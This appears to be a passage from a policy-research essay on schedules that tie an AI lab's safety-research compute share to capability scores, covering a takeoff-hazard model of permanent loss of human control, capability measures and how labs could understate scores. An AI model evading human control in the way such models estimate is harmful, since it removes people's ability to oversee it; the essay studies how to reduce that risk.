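Crossing a threshold also creates a practical problem, because a lab can reassign chips faster than it can expand its safety teams. Suppose the imaginary lab's safety teams can make good use of 10,000 units this quarter and 25 percent more each quarter after that. If the step rule requires 30,000 units per quarter starting next quarter, the teams can make good use of only 12,500 in the first quarter under the rule and about 24,400 in the fourth. Over that year, they would have no good use for about 48,000 of the 120,000 required units. The lab might leave the chips idle, run poor experiments, or relabel other work as safety research.

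A sliding scale helps by making the lab start earlier. The amount the lab owes rises smoothly with the score, but it can still jump from one quarter to the next, because scores often jump when a lab finishes a new model. If the score goes from 172 to 185 in a quarter, the lab owes 13,000 more units at once.

Two additions control how quickly the new share takes effect. A notice period delays it for a fixed time after the lab crosses the threshold, giving the lab time to hire and plan. A phase-in raises the share gradually over several quarters. The next table shows what the lab would owe if its score rose from 178 to 186 and stayed there for a year.

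| Design | Before | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Units owed over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 120,000 |
| Step with two quarters' notice | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 80,000 |
| Step with a phase-in of 5 points a quarter | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 90,000 |
| Sliding scale | 18% | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% | 104,000 |
| Sliding scale, rising at most 5 points a quarter | 18% | 23% | 26% | 26% | 26% | 101,000 |

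If the lab's teams expand at the same 25 percent rate, the phase-in cuts the compute they can't use from about 48,000 units to 18,000. The notice period cuts it to about 16,000, assuming the teams can prepare for more compute before they receive it. Under the plain sliding scale, only about 3,500 units go unused, because the teams were already using 18,000 units when the new model arrived.

A phase-in also weakens the incentive to stay below the threshold. If a point is worth 4,000 units, the lab needs to be only 1.25 points past 180 to break even in the first quarter, when it owes 5,000 extra units. That rises to 2.5 points in the second quarter, 3.75 in the third and 5 in the fourth. A lab that kept pace would never lose by crossing. Two quarters' notice has a similar effect, since a lab at 182 that expects to reach 186 within six months has no reason to wait. Neither the phase-in nor the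 notice helps much if the lab expects to stay at 182 for years, because it will eventually owe the full 20,000 extra units a quarter.

Both delay safety research. Under the phase-in, the lab owes 30,000 fewer units in the first year than under the plain step rule, and by the time safety gets its full share, the lab may have a much stronger model. The rule could require the lab to make up the difference later, once its safety teams can use the compute, but that research would come too late to protect anyone from the earlier models. Starting the phase-in at 175 would bring the research forward but give the lab a reason to stay below 175.

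## How much protection does a finer schedule add over a single step?

A sliding scale spreads out a lab's obligations, but that alone doesn't make anyone safer. The most detailed numbers on protection come from Gan's model of how a lab divides its compute. In that model, changing the safety share once achieves about 83 percent of the improvement over a flat share that a twelve-segment schedule achieves. However, the model's best schedules start high and fall, while the imaginary lab's rules all rise.

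### How the model works

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, F, goes from 0 to 1 over the period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Full speed means the lab keeps its starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers.

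The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, λ, is the rate per month at which it happens if it hasn't happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the monthly danger of running a model of capability F, k(F) is the danger of each further gain in capability, and the pace is how fast capability is rising. S is safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both dangers. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386 and the probability is 75 percent.

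Each month, safety research adds this much to S, where s is safety's percentage of all compute:

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5)]

When safety gets the usual 5 percent of compute, half of the lab's learning comes from studying the models it has deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns, so raising safety's share to 20 percent speeds up learning by only 50 percent.

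A regulator limits what the lab can sacrifice for safety. Under the service budget in the main comparison, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. The regulator also requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could catch up in about that time. In the comparison below, capability research keeps its 50 percent of compute, so every level arrives on time and all the extra safety compute comes from customer services. The largest flat safety share the service budget then allows is 14.8 percent.

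### One switch or twelve segments

| Schedule | Probability of catastrophe | Gain over the flat share, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75.00% | |
| Flat safety share | 57.68% | 0 |
| One switch | 52.14% | 5.54 |
| Six segments | 51.14% | 6.54 |
| Twelve segments | 51.01% | 6.67 |

One switch provides 5.54 of the 6.67 points of risk reduction, or 83 percent, and six segments provide 98 percent. Gan also tried 16 and 24 segments, which changed the risk by at most 0.06 points, so a smooth formula would add almost nothing.

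The size of the budget matters more than the shape of the schedule. If customers can give up 34.5 percent of their services, the flat safety share rises to about 31 percent of compute and the risk falls to 40.91 percent, which is 10 percentage points lower than with the twelve-segment schedule on the smaller budget. Anyone with limited bargaining power over a lab should probably ask for more safety compute before asking for a finer schedule.

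The risk levels deserve little trust. Gan took the 75 percent full-speed risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also guessed that a good system of risk limits could cut it to 40 percent. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect. The finding that twelve segments leave less risk than a flat share is more reliable than the levels. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, a flat share leaves 16.34 percent and twelve segments leave 13.76 percent. At a full-speed risk of 75 percent, the gain from twelve segments ranged from 4.8 to 8.5 points as the other assumptions about hazard and safety productivity changed.

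### What a misplaced switch costs

The best single switch gives safety 25.8 percent of all compute until F reaches 0.3, and 5 percent after that. Capability rises slowly at first, so F doesn't reach 0.3 until around month 12 of the 18. As shares of research compute, the two levels are about 34 and 9 percent, roughly the reverse of the imaginary lab's step rule.

Moving the switch gives these results. The months follow from Gan's equations, and the last column shows how much of the 5.54-point gain survives.

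| Capability at the switch | Month | Probability of catastrophe | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 55.24% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 53.73% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 9.7 | 52.29% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 12.1 | 52.14% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 53.63% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 16.7 | 55.40% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 17.7 | 56.98% | 13% |

Moderate errors in placing the switch make little difference, since a switch anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 comes within 0.7 points of the best result. But waiting until 0.9 loses 4.84 points, about four times what a lab gains by going from one well-placed switch to twelve segments.

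These figures understate the loss from a real mistake, because Gan chose the best pair of shares for each switch. Suppose a lab planned to devote 25.8 percent to safety until 0.3 but never recognized that it had reached the milestone. Its customers would lose about 27 percent of their services, more than twice the budget.

The model also leaves out the disruption caused by the switch. A lab that started with 100 units of compute would have about four times as much by month 12, and its safety research would drop from about 104 units to 20 at once. A real safety team would find that hard to plan for, and would also struggle to absorb a sudden tripling.

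### Why the best schedules start high

The twelve-segment schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research. It lowers the share in every segment until it reaches the 5 percent minimum at F = 0.5. Gan derives the direction from a formula for how fast the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should change, in proportional terms:

2 × (growth of safety productivity) − 2λ/A − G + 2r − μ × pace

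A is the hazard still ahead, G is the growth rate of compute, r is the discount rate on customer services, and μ measures how much those services improve as models get better. Capability research is fixed at 50 percent, and safety and customer services split the other half, so safety's share falls when the ratio falls.

The negative terms favor starting early. The first, 2λ/A, arises because earlier knowledge protects for longer. The other two arise because each percentage point of compute becomes more valuable to customers as total compute grows and the models improve. Discounting weakly favors starting later. If safety productivity stays constant, the ratio falls by at least 10.46 percent a month, even ignoring the hazard and the better models.

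Gan states the assumptions behind this: the service budget gives a unit of services the same weight at every date, the danger ends with the takeoff period, and safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. The last assumption is hard to believe. Five percent of the lab's compute at month 18 is eight times as much as 5 percent at the start, yet in the model the lab learns no more from it. If the part of learning that needs compute grew with the square root of total compute, the G term would cancel out, but the advantage of protecting more of the future would remain.

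Rising safety productivity could reverse the decline only if it grew by more than 5.5 percent a month and more than 3.16-fold over the whole period. A threefold rise, which Gan considers as one possibility, isn't enough.

### What happens if the schedule rises instead

Gan reports the best schedule of each type, and none of them rises. The same equations give approximate results for rising schedules that cost customers the same 11.5 percent.

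| Safety's share of all compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 5%, then 16.5% from F = 0.1 | 63% |
| 5%, then 21.4% from F = 0.3 | 69% |
| 5%, then 29.4% from F = 0.5 | 72% |
| 5%, then 10.4%, 15.8% and 21.2% from F = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 | 66% |

All four rising schedules do worse than the flat share. The step at 0.5 raises safety's share to nearly six times its earlier level but cuts the full-speed risk by only about 3 points, because it comes in month 15 and leaves little time to learn anything. The staircase in the last row does better than the single steps at 0.3 and 0.5 but worse than the single step at 0.1. The benefit comes from starting early, so a sliding scale is better than a threshold mainly when it starts to rise sooner.

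### The case for later effort

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Gan about when extra time is most valuable. It objects that if a regulator slows AI by holding capability research to a constant share of compute, most of the extra time comes while capability is low. It would rather have that time later, when going too fast is riskier and smarter AI systems can help.

Gan's equations support the claim about which part of the capability range takes the most time. Halving capability research's share delays the end of the takeoff period by 4.1 months, and about 3.7 of those months fall in the first half of the range. But this argument is about slowing capability research, which Gan's main comparison keeps at full speed. Someone could want safety research early and a slowdown late. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum for safety research does rise, from about 5 percent to about 25 percent,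 but mostly because the project wants to test the enforcement scheme before putting much compute through it.

Gan (2026) tests this more directly in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by examining when to begin a 12-month pause in capability research that frees compute for safety research. The best time depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether what researchers learn early still applies to later models.

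| Rise in safety productivity | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Threefold | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| None | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Threefold | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both things happen, and the gain is then about 3 points. Both are plausible, though. Methods developed on today's models may work badly on very different ones, and someone who expects AI agents to do most safety research may expect the productivity of that research to rise far more than threefold. That person has a reasonable case for saving some effort for later.

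A pause that begins too late still adds more danger than it removes. In a simplified version of the model with no loss of knowledge, the cutoff is month 15.9 for a short pause with safety research at its usual 5 percent. By then the current AI model is already dangerous to keep running, and little of the takeoff period remains in which new knowledge could reduce the danger.

Early effort also lowered the risk more reliably across ten versions of how safety research might work. Gan found that minimum compute shares for safety and customers lowered the risk in every version, by 15 to 71 points, and that an early pause with extra safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. A cap on monthly risk, which mostly slows development late, could lower the risk by 74 points or raise it by 24.

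*Slowing AI*, an online essay, adds that a leading lab that uses up its lead now can't use it later. This is a reason to be careful with early pauses. The concern matters less for a safety share that customers pay for, because it doesn't slow the lab down.

### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

Gan's test of 13 versions of safety research found that committing early to a flat share adds little catastrophe risk if there is no capability spillover. Some versions have weaker productivity, knowledge that fades, danger that continues after the takeoff period, or spillover. A regulator picks one flat share that must meet the service budget and the deadline in all 13. The regulator's regret in each version is the difference in catastrophe risk, in percentage points, between that share and the best flat share for that version.

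At the 11.5 percent budget, regret is at most 0.15 points in the ten versions without spillover. It reaches 5.90 points in the versions with spillover, where each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research does.

Under the chosen rule, which gives safety 14.5 percent, spillover raises the risk only slightly, from 58.05 to 58.68 percent, when it is the only change from the baseline. The regret arises because the safety work also speeds up better models, so customers lose fewer services and a regulator who knew this could have chosen a larger safety share. Learning whether spillover was present would remove the 5.90 points of regret, but learning whether safety research was weak would not change the worst case.

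A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the chosen rule leaves a risk of 96.75 percent, compared with 97.92 percent at full speed. Regret is tiny in that case only because no feasible flat share lowers the risk much. The test also covers only flat shares, so it doesn't show that a regulator could safely choose the timing of a switch in advance.

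### Who gives up the compute

A safety share of research compute, like the imaginary lab's, leaves less compute for capability research, whereas in Gan's main comparison the safety compute comes from customers. Gan also ran schedules that could take compute from either. The result depends on how much compute customers can use after the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its half.

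If customers can use all the compute, they lose a lot from any delay in finishing, and letting the twelve-segment schedule cut capability research lowers the risk by only 0.002 points. If customers can never use more than 45 percent of the compute, they lose less from delay, and the best schedules take some compute from capability research. In that case, the risk is 54.83 percent with a flat share, 51.06 percent with one switch and 50.10 percent with twelve segments. One switch still achieves about 80 percent of the risk reduction that twelve segments do, so that finding doesn't depend on customers being able to use all the compute.

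The cheaper source of compute for safety can also vary by lab. At this budget, Gan finds that capability research should give up some compute for safety once it uses more than about 64 percent of the lab's compute, regardless of how much customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share may be below 64 percent, but it gives some support to taking compute for safety from research at a lab like Anthropic.

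Gan also assumes that the lab obeys the rule and that rivals don't react to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance. When the risk of disaster, the pace of safety progress and the firms' payoffs are all low, the firms race. They also find it harder to keep slowing down together when each can hide its internal capabilities for a while. A schedule that looks like a small burden for one obedient lab could therefore be much harder to keep in a race, especially if it depends on an unreleased model's score.

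### Staircases as a compromise

A staircase with a few levels looks like a reasonable compromise between a single step and a formula. In Gan's model, six levels achieve nearly as much as twelve, and each change is smaller than the single step's drop from 25.8 to 5 percent. If the lab misjudges one milestone, the error is smaller than with a single step and lasts only until the next milestone. But every milestone is another thing to measure and argue about. The 1.0 points that six levels add over a single step may not be worth five milestones if outsiders can only roughly estimate where a lab stands.

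For a lab that insists on a rising schedule, the starting level matters more than the number of levels. The imaginary lab's schedule stays at 10 percent until its index reaches 175. Starting at 20 percent and rising later to 25 and 30 would require more safety research at the start and need fewer thresholds, though it would cost the lab more. A higher starting level seems a better concession for the lab to make than smaller increases in a schedule that starts rising late.

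The later stairs could remain open to revision, since nobody yet knows whether late safety research will be much more productive. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator facing a developer that may know more about a technology and care less about its harms. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how much the developer can scale up the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. The proof doesn't apply to a staircase, because the cap limits speed and doesn't set a safety share. But it suggests that a lab should publish, along with its first stair, what evidence would change the next one.

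## How precisely can outsiders place a developer on the schedule?

Outsiders can usually place a released model within a few points on a capability index. Placing the lab is harder, because the schedule depends on its most capable model, which it may not have released. The research group Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a lab that withholds its newest model for three months is about 3.5 points ahead of its public position, and a lab improving twice as fast is 7 points ahead.

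The gap has already affected one public estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the company's newer internal models were included. But access doesn't resolve all the uncertainty. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

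A good signal would cover unreleased models, have a small error and be hard for the lab to lower without actually holding back. None of the four main candidates meets all three conditions.

| Signal | Who can measure it | Are unreleased models covered? | Main weakness | How a lab could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The lab exactly, outsiders roughly | If the lab reports them | Ignores better algorithms | Leave some training runs out of the count |
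| Epoch Capabilities Index | Anyone who can run the model | If the lab tests them or gives access | Loses precision when tests become too easy | Test with little effort, or choose unflattering tests |
| Perplexity | Anyone with the base model and the test text | If the lab tests them or gives access | Ignores later stages of training | Shift improvements to those later stages |
| AI-led research | The lab, or an outsider with its work records | Indirectly, when staff use them for research | Depends on judging who led a task | Classify borderline tasks as led by people |

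### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a lab uses to train a model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the training time. For example, 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 60 days, do about 10²⁶ operations. An outsider who guessed 90 days instead of 60 would estimate 1.6 × 10²⁶.

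Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years.

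If Anthropic had promised a larger safety share for any model above 10²⁶ operations, most of its 2026 models would not have triggered the promise. This could happen without the company trying to stay below the threshold, because any lab that finds a way to train a good model with less compute will want to use it, whatever its safety commitments. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold applies only to increasingly capable models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

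A sliding scale based on compute has the same problem. A lab could train a better model with half the compute and owe a smaller safety share.

The rule could instead lower the line every year to match the improvement in algorithms, but then the parties would have to agree on the rate. The example in Anthropic's policy uses a threefold gain per year, not sixfold. After two years, a line that started at 10²⁶ would stand at 1.1 × 10²⁵ with threefold gains and 2.8 × 10²⁴ with sixfold gains, a fourfold difference. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is a good reason to commit a share of it to safety, but it doesn't make compute a good measure of how capable a particular model is.

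### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, by the count that Todd gives in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It relies on item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who sat different exams. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model needn't take every test. In the usual form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

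1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. The method looks for the values that best fit all the known scores.

Tests that are too easy make the index less precise, as the equation shows. If a is 0.1, a model at 178 should get 69 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 170, and a model at 181 should get 75 percent. On a benchmark of difficulty 140, the same models should get 97.8 and 98.4 percent. If each benchmark has 200 questions, chance typically shifts a score by about 3 percentage points on the harder one and 1 point on the easier one. The harder benchmark can therefore help to separate the two models, but the easier one is nearly useless for that purpose.

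This difficulty has affected METR's separate measure of how long a task AI can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR could barely put an upper limit on its ability.

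The index has been more precise so far. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, and OpenAI's older o3 at 147.1, with a range of 145.3 to 148.5. A fair round figure for the error is three points in either direction, which equals about 11 weeks of progress at the recent pace. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score by early November, at 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A lab with that model would owe 14 percent on the sliding scale, or 11 to 17 percent allowing for the error. Under the step rule, it would owe 10 percent with or without the error.

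For unreleased models, outsiders mostly depend on the developer. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks to the public ones. It has shared the results as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that plot. Because the two versions use different tests, a score of 180 on one may not mean the same as 180 on the other. A commitment should therefore name the version it uses. It should also say what happens when someone adds a benchmark, since refitting the index can change the scores of models already on it.

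Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, the way one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Better testing can't solve this problem. A formula that adds one percentage point of safety for each index point treats the gain from 171 to 172 as equal in importance to the gain from 188 to 189. The step rule only needs to sort models into those above 180 and those below. This advantage of thresholds is real but modest, because drafters of a formula can decide what share seems right at several scores and draw a line through them without believing that every point is an equal improvement.

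High scores attract customers, which gives labs a strong reason not to understate a public score. The usual way to cheat on a benchmark, training a model on the test questions, would raise the score and so increase the lab's safety obligations. Neither of these deters a lab from understating the score of an internal model that no customer will see.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a different common measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability, p, that the model gave to the actual next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), so lower means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token. The model with which OpenAI began to get groundbreaking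 results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47 percent.

Perplexity has two advantages over compute and benchmarks. A lab can calculate it long before release, when a model has been through only pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI's published graph, for example, includes an unreleased internal model. Perplexity also reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations misses. For this reason, a METR employee, speaking personally in a comment quoted by thezvi, considers it a better basis than compute for limiting the pace of AI.

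But perplexity leaves out what happens after pretraining, when companies train models to follow instructions and to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If OpenAI had tied its safety share to perplexity in 2023, the share would hardly have risen even as its models improved enormously.

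Scores from different labs are also hard to compare because labs use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total −ln(p) of 200. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has suggested reporting bits per byte instead. This measure converts the total to bits and divides it by the number of bytes in the passage, which gives 0.29 for both models.

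Dividing by length doesn't correct for differences in training data. OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, as the Hindustan Times explains in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained on a lot of similar code will do better on it than an equally capable model trained on more novels. Outsiders also need OpenAI's permission to use the text. Microsoft got permission and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model. Because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, that score is directly comparable with OpenAI's.

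A formula based on perplexity would have another problem near the bottom of the scale. Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. OpenAI expects that as models approach the limit, smaller drops in perplexity will come with larger gains in ability. If so, a formula that added the same safety share for each drop of 0.01 would fall further behind those gains.

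Pachocki proposed a kind of threshold, under which developers would agree not to pass a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For a safety share, perplexity would probably work best as a cross-check. If a lab's perplexity fell sharply while its reported index stayed at 179, an assessor would know to ask about its newest model.

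### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how the company works, not what any one model can do. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and people only supervise. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic classified its work using internal records such as Slack messages, and found no work at AL5. The 26 percent of research that Claude led in August 2026 is the share at AL4.

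The share of research led by AI depends heavily on where an assessor draws the line between AL3 and AL4. AI worked at AL3 or above on more than 90 percent of the research and led 26 percent (AL4 or above), so at least 64 percent was at AL3. If a second assessor moved a tenth of that AL3 work up one level, the share led by AI would rise to about 32 percent. A lab could just as easily lower the share by having its staff give the AI more detailed instructions, without making its models any less capable.

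Unreleased models count towards this index if the staff use them, which is an advantage over any measure based on public models. But outsiders can't calculate it from public information. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic thinks other frontier developers could produce the same index from their own data and have a third party validate it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company's embedded evaluators will monitor such figures. Until several labs have produced the index and had it validated, using the same rules for classifying tasks, it is better suited to tracking one company over time than to deciding what that company's commitments require.

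Of the four signals, a capability index suits a safety share best, if the tests include unreleased models and someone outside the lab can repeat them.

### What a three-point error does

Suppose the imaginary lab uses such an index, and a measured score can be up to three points too high or too low. The table shows what the lab might have to do at four true scores.

| True score | Measured score | Step | Staircase | Sliding scale |
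|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 169 to 175 | 10% | 10% or 15% | 10% to 15% |
| 178 | 175 to 181 | 10% or 30% | 15% or 20% | 15% to 21% |
| 181 | 178 to 184 | 10% or 30% | 15% or 20% | 18% to 24% |
| 192 | 189 to 195 | 30% | 25% or 30% | 29% to 30% |

At 178, the lab should owe 18,000 units of research compute a quarter on the sliding scale, and the error can change that by at most 3,000. Under the step rule, it should owe 10,000 but could be told to deliver 30,000. At 172, the error can't change what the lab owes under the step rule, but it can still change the sliding-scale amount by up to 3,000 units.

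Over the whole range of scores, the two designs are equally sensitive to error. If every score reads three points too high, the lab reaches each level of the schedule three points too early. It owes 20 extra percentage points under the step rule while its true score rises from 177 to 180, or up to 3 extra percentage points under the sliding scale while its true score rises from 167 to 190. Under either design, a lab that gains 14 points a year owes about 17,000 extra units in total. Any schedule that rises from 10 to 30 percent gives the same total, because the error changes the scores at which the increase happens but not its size.

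An assessor needs precise measurements for a short time under the step rule, and reasonably good ones for much longer under the sliding scale. An error of three points matters under the step rule only between 177 and 183, a range that a lab gaining 14 points a year crosses in about five months. Under the sliding scale, it matters from 167 to 193, or for about 22 months. An assessor with a small budget might do well under a step rule by making rough checks until the lab reaches about 175 and then testing its models intensively. But noticing when the lab gets there requires some information about its unreleased models. A missed or careless test does less harm under the sliding scale.

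### Averaging

Repeating the tests on the same model reduces random error. If readings follow a bell curve, with 90 percent of them within three points of the true score, a lab at 178 has a 14 percent chance of a reading of 180 or more, which would wrongly triple its safety share under the step rule. Averaging four independent runs halves the random error and lowers that chance to about 1 percent. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because repeating the tests can't correct for an ability that all the benchmarks miss.

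Averaging over time is riskier. Suppose the lab's true scores over four quarters are 170.5, 174, 177.5 and 181. Their average is 175.75, more than five points below the latest score. A rule based on that average would require 10 percent instead of 30 under the step design, and about 16 percent instead of 21 under the sliding scale. The delay would therefore do more harm than the three-point error that averaging was meant to reduce. A long averaging window makes sense only when scores are changing slowly.

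A window stops a lab near 180 from bouncing between 10 and 30 percent. A rule that lets the share rise but never fall would also prevent this, but it would make chance errors permanent. A lab that stayed at 178 for a year, with one fresh test each quarter, would have a 44 percent chance of at least one reading of 180 or more. After such a reading, it would be held to 30 percent from then on. On the sliding scale, the same rule would on average raise its share only from 18 percent to about 20. Requiring a second set of tests before a step takes effect would be safer, as long as the lab had to finish them within weeks.

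### Acting on the upper end of the range

A schedule can also copy Anthropic's "cannot rule out" rule by using the highest plausible score given the test results. With an error of three points, a lab with a measured score of 178 would be treated as a 181. It would owe 30 percent under the step rule and 21 percent under the sliding scale.

Under the step rule, this caution adds 20,000 units a quarter to what a lab owes if its measured score is from 177 up to 180, and nothing at other scores. Under the sliding scale, it adds 3,000 units a quarter at scores from 170 to 187. By helping to make the tests more precise, a lab can therefore reduce what it owes at nearly any score under the sliding scale, but only near the threshold under the step rule.

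Real error ranges are often lopsided, which makes the upper end harder to predict. Epoch AI's upper figure was 4.4 points above the main estimate for Gemini 3 Pro but 1.5 points above for o3. So two labs with the same main estimate could owe different shares because one lab's model had taken more of the harder tests. That seems fair if both models could have taken them, but the rule should specify how to calculate the range.

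The range can also become too wide to be informative. METR's upper figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five times its main estimate, mainly because the test had too few hard tasks. With a range that wide, a threshold based on the upper end could take effect years before models actually reach it, and a sliding scale would probably go straight to its ceiling of 30 percent. The assessor needs harder tests before that happens, and the commitment should require the lab to pay for them once its models solve most of the existing ones.

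## How could the share of research spent on safety be measured?

An assessor who has determined the lab's index score knows what share of its research the lab committed to spend on safety, but still has to find out what share it spent. The best public figure of this kind comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that about 6 percent of the compute it had used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20 went to safety.

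### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic classified its own research. It counted work such as alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and evaluations as safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The safety figure also leaves out the compute that runs safety classifiers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic calls its estimate conservative for both reasons.

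How conservative Anthropic's rule is depends on how much mixed work there was. If 10 percent of research compute went to work that served both purposes, safety's share would be 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 11 percent if the company counted half of the mixed work as safety, and 16 percent if it counted all of it. A lab could avoid disputes over how to count mixed work by reporting it as a separate category.

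Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12 percent, and news reports differ on what it measures. Soni, Infobae and IT之家, all writing within a day of the announcement, describe it as the share of compute for AI-run research that goes to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI-run research, which would not measure safety work. The first reading is much more likely. The range of 6 to 12 percent that Scripps News gave for "safety monitoring" probably comes from the same two figures and, if so, describes research rather than monitoring.

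The two percentages limit how much of the research compute the agents could have used. If their compute is part of the same total, it can't be more than half, because 12 percent of half is the entire 6 percent that went to safety. If the agents used a quarter of the total, safety got 12 percent of their compute and 4 percent of the rest.

Over a period as short as a week, safety's share of compute can also change even when the amount of safety work does not. Suppose a lab's safety teams use 6 units of compute every week, while its capability teams use 94 units in a week with a large training run and 54 in a week without one. Safety's share is 6 percent in the first week and 10 percent in the second.

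Anthropic's IPO filing gives its total compute cost but not safety's share of it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company as saying it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Compute cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, of which the site estimates at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. If safety had received 6 percent of that $5.93 billion, its share would have been about $356 million, or 4 percent of the total compute bill. This figure is rough because the sample week fell after the period and some internal use isn't research.

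Safety research shares a pool of chips with other work, so an auditor can't look up a separate bill for it. The auditor has to calculate safety's share from internal records of how the chips were used.

### Why compute, money and staff give different answers

Anthropic warned that the compute share doesn't represent its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher studying a model's inner workings may need a few dozen chips for an afternoon, while training a new model may take many thousands of chips for months.

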